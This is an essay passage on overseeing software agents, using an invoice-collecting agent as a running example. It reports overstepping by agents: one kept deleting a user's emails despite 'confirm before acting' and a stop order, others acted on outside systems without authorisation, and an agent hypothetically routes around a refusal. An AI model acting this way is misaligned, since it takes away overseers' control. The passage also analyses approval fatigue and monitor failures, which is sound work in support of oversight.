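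States could find out how much they agree by judging specific cases before they negotiate wording. During the September session, UNIDIR held four workshops where delegates could apply humanitarian law to realistic scenarios, according to the UNODA programme for the meeting. If the expert group did the same formally and recorded each delegation's verdict, it could learn whether states that argue about the order of two nouns would still permit and forbid much the same weapons, and whether states that use the same phrase would disagree about which to allow. The thresholds the ICRC left unspecified would be a good place to start. The group could ask, for example, how many hours the harbour boat may stay out before someone has to check again what else is in the water.

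## How the concept applies to software agents

A software agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending emails or changing records. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Diplomats have spent years discussing how long an armed boat may stay out and how often it may fire, and managers now face milder versions of these questions with software agents.

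Suppose the finance manager of a tent rental firm finds 200 unpaid invoices in the accounts. She tells an agent to clear them by the end of the month and gives it access to the accounting system and her email.

### What the manager hands over

A person who has a software agent write to her customers delegates the choice of steps to it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may use different tools each time it receives the same request, go back after a failure, and divide the task in ways nobody anticipated. She also delegates the use of her accounts, so customers will receive letters from her address that she has never read.

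*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes agents that follow a strict specification from agents that may set their own sub-goals. An agent that sets its own sub-goals can also decide which parts of the job to give to other agents, so the manager who assigned the job has handed over some of the decisions about delegation.

Her wording leaves many choices open. "Clear" presumably means "collect the money", but an agent could clear the list by writing off the debts. She therefore adds rules, which divide the choices as follows.

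| Action | Who chooses it |
|---|---|
| Collecting the debts this month, using an agent | The manager |
| Leaving disputed invoices alone | A rule she has set |
| Offering a discount for immediate payment | A rule limits each offer to 5 per cent, and the agent chooses who gets one |
| Deciding whom to write to first, and in what tone | The agent |
| Searching her email for old promises to pay | The agent |
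| Starting a second agent to trace customers who have moved | The agent |
| Passing a customer to a debt collector | The manager, because a rule requires the agent to ask |

The discount rule looks precise, but the agent could give a customer 5 per cent off three times in a row, each time on the already reduced price. The customer would save more than 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³), although each offer kept to the rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Customers might learn to exploit this. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude gave employees steep discounts when they asked, sold metal cubes below cost and lost money.

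A rule also needs something to enforce it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. In 2026, some AI developers' own agents also acted on outside systems without authorisation. The manager would be safer giving the agent a login that cannot write off debts than telling it not to write them off.

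### Reasons a colleague would pick up

An assistant who had worked at the firm for years would need fewer rules. He would know that the village school always pays, though always late, and that the firm doesn't threaten customers who are in trouble.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which Kevin Baum and three colleagues wrote in September 2026, explains why an agent can't be expected to know an organisation's long-term plans, commitments and norms. Human delegates learn these through training and by working alongside other people. If they misunderstand something, their manager can find out in conversation and correct them. An agent hasn't learned them this way, and the manager cannot be sure that talking to it will change how it acts later. The manager therefore has to write down the long-term reasons before the agent starts, in a form that the agent can act on and the manager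 can check afterwards.

This contrast is somewhat exaggerated. A new temporary worker doesn't know about the school either, whereas an agent can read ten years of correspondence and ask questions. But the manager can't easily check what the agent has inferred from the correspondence. Baum and colleagues also cite evidence that language models do well on neatly presented ethical problems but struggle to notice morally important details among irrelevant ones. An agent reading an inbox might, for example, miss a brief mention of a funeral in a long complaint about tent pegs.

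They call the written reasons a "normative agenda". It states the task's purposes, the limits of the agent's authority, what to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when the agent must hand a decision back. For the invoices, the manager might write that the aim is to recover money without losing good customers, that hardship is a reason for patience, and that the agent must ask her about anyone who mentions illness or a death. The document resembles Devitt's advance control directive, except that the manager expects to keep revising it. She inspects what the agent has done, discovers what she forgot to say, and rewrites the agenda for the next round.

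The agenda specifies which reasons the tracking condition refers to. An agent tracks the manager's reasons if its behaviour changes when her agenda changes, and she can test this. She could copy last month's invoices into a test system, add a rule that bereaved customers get three more months, and see whether the agent writes differently to the customer who mentioned the funeral. The account also answers Veluwenkamp's worry that tracking may not show whose reasons a system follows. The reasons in the agenda are the manager's because her job gives her a duty, which a passer-by does not have, to protect the firm's income and its customers' details.

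Tracing changes more for software agents. The usual test is whether someone could foresee and control what happened, but a manager who lets an agent send dozens of messages an hour has given up control over each one. The paper's test is whether her agenda, inspections and revisions were adequate for someone in her position. Even if they were, she must explain any harm that her role required her to guard against, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The paper calls this "strict moral answerability". She can be blamed only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

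### A week of invoices

To test the account, suppose 160 of the invoices are for £300 each, mostly to small traders, and 40 are for £6,000 each, to large companies. The small traders respond quickly to firm reminders and the large companies ignore them, so the agent concentrates on the traders. After a week it has cleared 75 per cent of the invoices (150 of 200) but recovered only about 16 per cent of the money owed (£45,000 of £288,000).

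Each reminder was reasonable, yet the agent has put the most pressure on the customers least able to pay and left most of the money uncollected. Baum and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent manages a researcher's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students seeking supervision.

The account deals well with this kind of failure. The manager probably wouldn't have noticed the pattern by approving reminders one at a time, but she can see it in a weekly summary and then tell the agent to start with the largest debts. The account also helps determine who should answer for the failure. If she left the size of debts out of her agenda, she specified the task badly. If she included it and the software didn't follow it, the provider has to explain why. If the summary showed the pattern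 on Tuesday and she didn't read it, she failed to inspect the agent's work.

It helps the traders who paid under pressure before anyone looked less. The paper suggests testing draft agendas in simulation, which might have revealed the problem, but only if the simulated companies also ignored their reminders. Strict answerability also closes a smaller gap than the one Matthias described, which concerned whom it would be fair to blame. If the agent sends a final demand to a man in intensive care and no record mentioned his illness, the manager owes him an explanation, but there may still be nobody it would be fair to blame.

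A more serious difficulty is that the paper only covers responsibility when one person supervises one or more agents. It leaves out institutional principals, oversight shared by several people, and agents that negotiate with one another. The manager is acting for a company where a director set the month-end target and a lawyer wrote the privacy policy, and her agent has already started a second agent. She can still use the agenda to find mistakes, but it won't settle how responsible each of these people is for them.

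### When an agent asks too often

The manager could avoid surprises by making the agent ask before every action. If each invoice took twelve actions, she would receive 2,400 requests, which would take more than 13 hours to review at 20 seconds each. She would probably stop reading them long before the end. Researchers call this approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, so reviewing requests takes attention away from the work the agent was meant to help with.

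The clearest measurements come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company's programming agent would submit its actions to an automatic check by default instead of asking the user. Users had been approving 97 per cent of the agent's requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one request for a plainly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

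The testers may have refused so few requests because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. That does not explain the decline, since they had no more to lose at the start. Fatigue may account for only part of the decline, because hasty testers may have got through more requests and so made more of the later decisions.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless, and it is also weak evidence of trust. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. An agent could therefore be wrong to treat fifty approvals as permission to stop asking. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't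 tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the manager refuses to let the agent telephone a customer at home without explaining why, it may visit his Facebook page instead.

Yan found that people who set rules for an agent in advance may not use them to decide much. In her study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model's review. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group's rate of blocking overreaching actions was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most of the decisions to them. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that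 went ahead.

Individual approval worked better here than in Anthropic's study, probably because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone and most people can judge "delete this email" more easily than a line of code. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show that the rules themselves made people less careful.

Tomašev and colleagues propose letting routine, low-risk steps go ahead without interruption and making the overseer slow down when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for example by requiring her to write a justification. The proposal starts from the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers will approve requests automatically if these come too often, and that a person whom an organisation includes only to absorb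 liability becomes a "moral crumple zone".

Under this proposal, the manager's agent would send ordinary reminders freely, but she would have to write a sentence explaining why a particular customer should go to a debt collector. Anthropic's figures give the idea some support. Users who approve nearly every individual command reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they seem to think harder about larger decisions. They may, however, reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises research in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than less.

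An agent that is meant to ask a person about important decisions may fail to recognise them. If it overlooks the funeral mentioned in the customer's email, it will treat the final demand for payment as routine and won't ask about it. Fixed rules about the type of action, such as always asking before involving a debt collector, apply whether or not the agent notices such details.

### Responsibility along a chain

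Suppose the tracing agent uses a search agent that another company sells, and the manager doesn't know the search agent exists. The search agent returns the wrong address, and a stranger opens a letter about someone else's debt.

Tomašev and colleagues want responsibility to pass up such a chain link by link. Each agent would check its subcontractors' work and answer for it to whoever engaged the agent, so it could not excuse itself by blaming them. Permissions should narrow at each step down the chain. The tracing agent, for example, needs names and old addresses, but not the amounts owed or the manager's password. For long chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and get new authorization from a person.

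An agent can't pay damages itself or suffer punishment, so it can accept liability only if a person, company or insurer takes responsibility for it. The company that sells the search agent could do so. But only the manager's firm is responsible for her own tracing agent, so a firebreak there would transfer no liability, though it could still be useful by making the agent stop and ask. The proposal therefore works best where a chain crosses from one company to another, because contracts already allocate responsibility there.

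The firm would also need records of who delegated what. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* offers a proof that audit logs and records of which event caused which cannot, in general, show which actions belonged to which delegation. If the firm's sales agent and invoice agent both use the search agent on the same morning, the log may record every search correctly without showing which task each one was for. Software would have to label the actions as they happen, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct the chain of delegation later.

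Knowing who acted does not show whether the action responded to a good reason. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) proposes that each consequential choice come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that an outsider can test. The search agent might record that it chose an address because two directories agreed, and that it would otherwise have reported no result. An investigator could alter one directory in a test copy and check whether the agent then reports no result. The proposal applies the idea behind tracking to every link in the chain, but the paper supports it with illustrations, not controlled evidence.

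### Control where work becomes permanent

People who use agents to write software have a similar problem, because the agents produce more code than anyone can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how one person with no formal training in software dealt with it. She used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records where they could.

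The operator kept control mainly at the points where the agents' work would become permanent or have real consequences. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, and the operator did not check it line by line. She approved the approach before work started, tried each change in a private test version, and decided whether to release it to real users. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. A bad lesson could affect everything they did afterwards. The agents had no access to the practice's live data.

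This arrangement worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. It was less reliable for things she could learn about only from other software. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that the backup was usable. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced results, so if 70 out of 100 checks passed, 10 failed and 20 never ran, it would show 87.5 per cent instead of 70. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

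The operator responded by having faults introduced deliberately to see whether her checks would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with 84 items from established security guidance and found that the checks covered 69. This is encouraging but does not establish that the platform was secure. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same flaws.

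A single case can show that this form of control is possible, but not how often it works. No similar project without these controls was available for comparison, so nobody knows whether they reduced the number of faults. The operator had also designed the process she was describing, and may have judged it too favorably.

The lesson applies only partly to invoices. There is a natural pause between writing code and releasing it, but a reminder takes effect as soon as the agent sends it. The manager can create such a pause by having the agent draft its letters before sending them. She could then approve the standard reminder once for all 200 customers and read in full only the dozen letters that threaten legal action. She should also check the bank balance herself, because an agent's report that customers have paid is also software-generated evidence.

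### Speed, scale and actions nobody can undo

Gardhouse and colleagues analyse why lawmakers' usual forms of oversight work less well for agents. Agents can act faster than people can follow, so the manager's agent might send all 200 reminders while she reads the first. Several agents may also work at once and affect one another.

They also doubt that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier safe state, will always be effective. An event-triggered shutdown works only if somebody has specified the right events beforehand, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause problems nobody anticipated. A rollback could restore the previous night's accounts if the backup works, but it could not undo the effect of a threatening letter already sent to a customer.

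More oversight makes an agent less useful, because people use agents to avoid doing or watching the work themselves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes reduced step-by-step supervision as part of the product. As people inspect an agent less, accountability depends more on permissions, records and whatever else replaces their inspection.

How useful the agent remains depends on where the manager puts her effort. Suppose chasing the invoices by hand would take her 40 hours. If she approves all 2,400 actions, she spends over 13 hours and saves fewer than 27. If she instead spends three hours writing the agenda, reading the serious letters and inspecting the weekly pattern, she saves 37 hours and is more likely to be paying attention. But she has to accept that some bad reminders will go out, which is reasonable when the goods are tents but would not be if they were medicines.

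The law offers the manager little guidance. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act assumes that people can understand a system's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse it, which is often hard with agents. Providers of high-risk systems may leave some oversight measures for the user's organisation to implement. But beyond appointing competent overseers and monitoring the system, the organisation has no clear duty to adopt complex measures. Baum and colleagues are more hopeful and think the Act's duties on organisations that use high-risk systems could include writing and maintaining an agenda. Even if they are right, many agents do not count as high-risk. An agent that chases payments for tents may well not, in which case these duties would not require the manager to supervise it.
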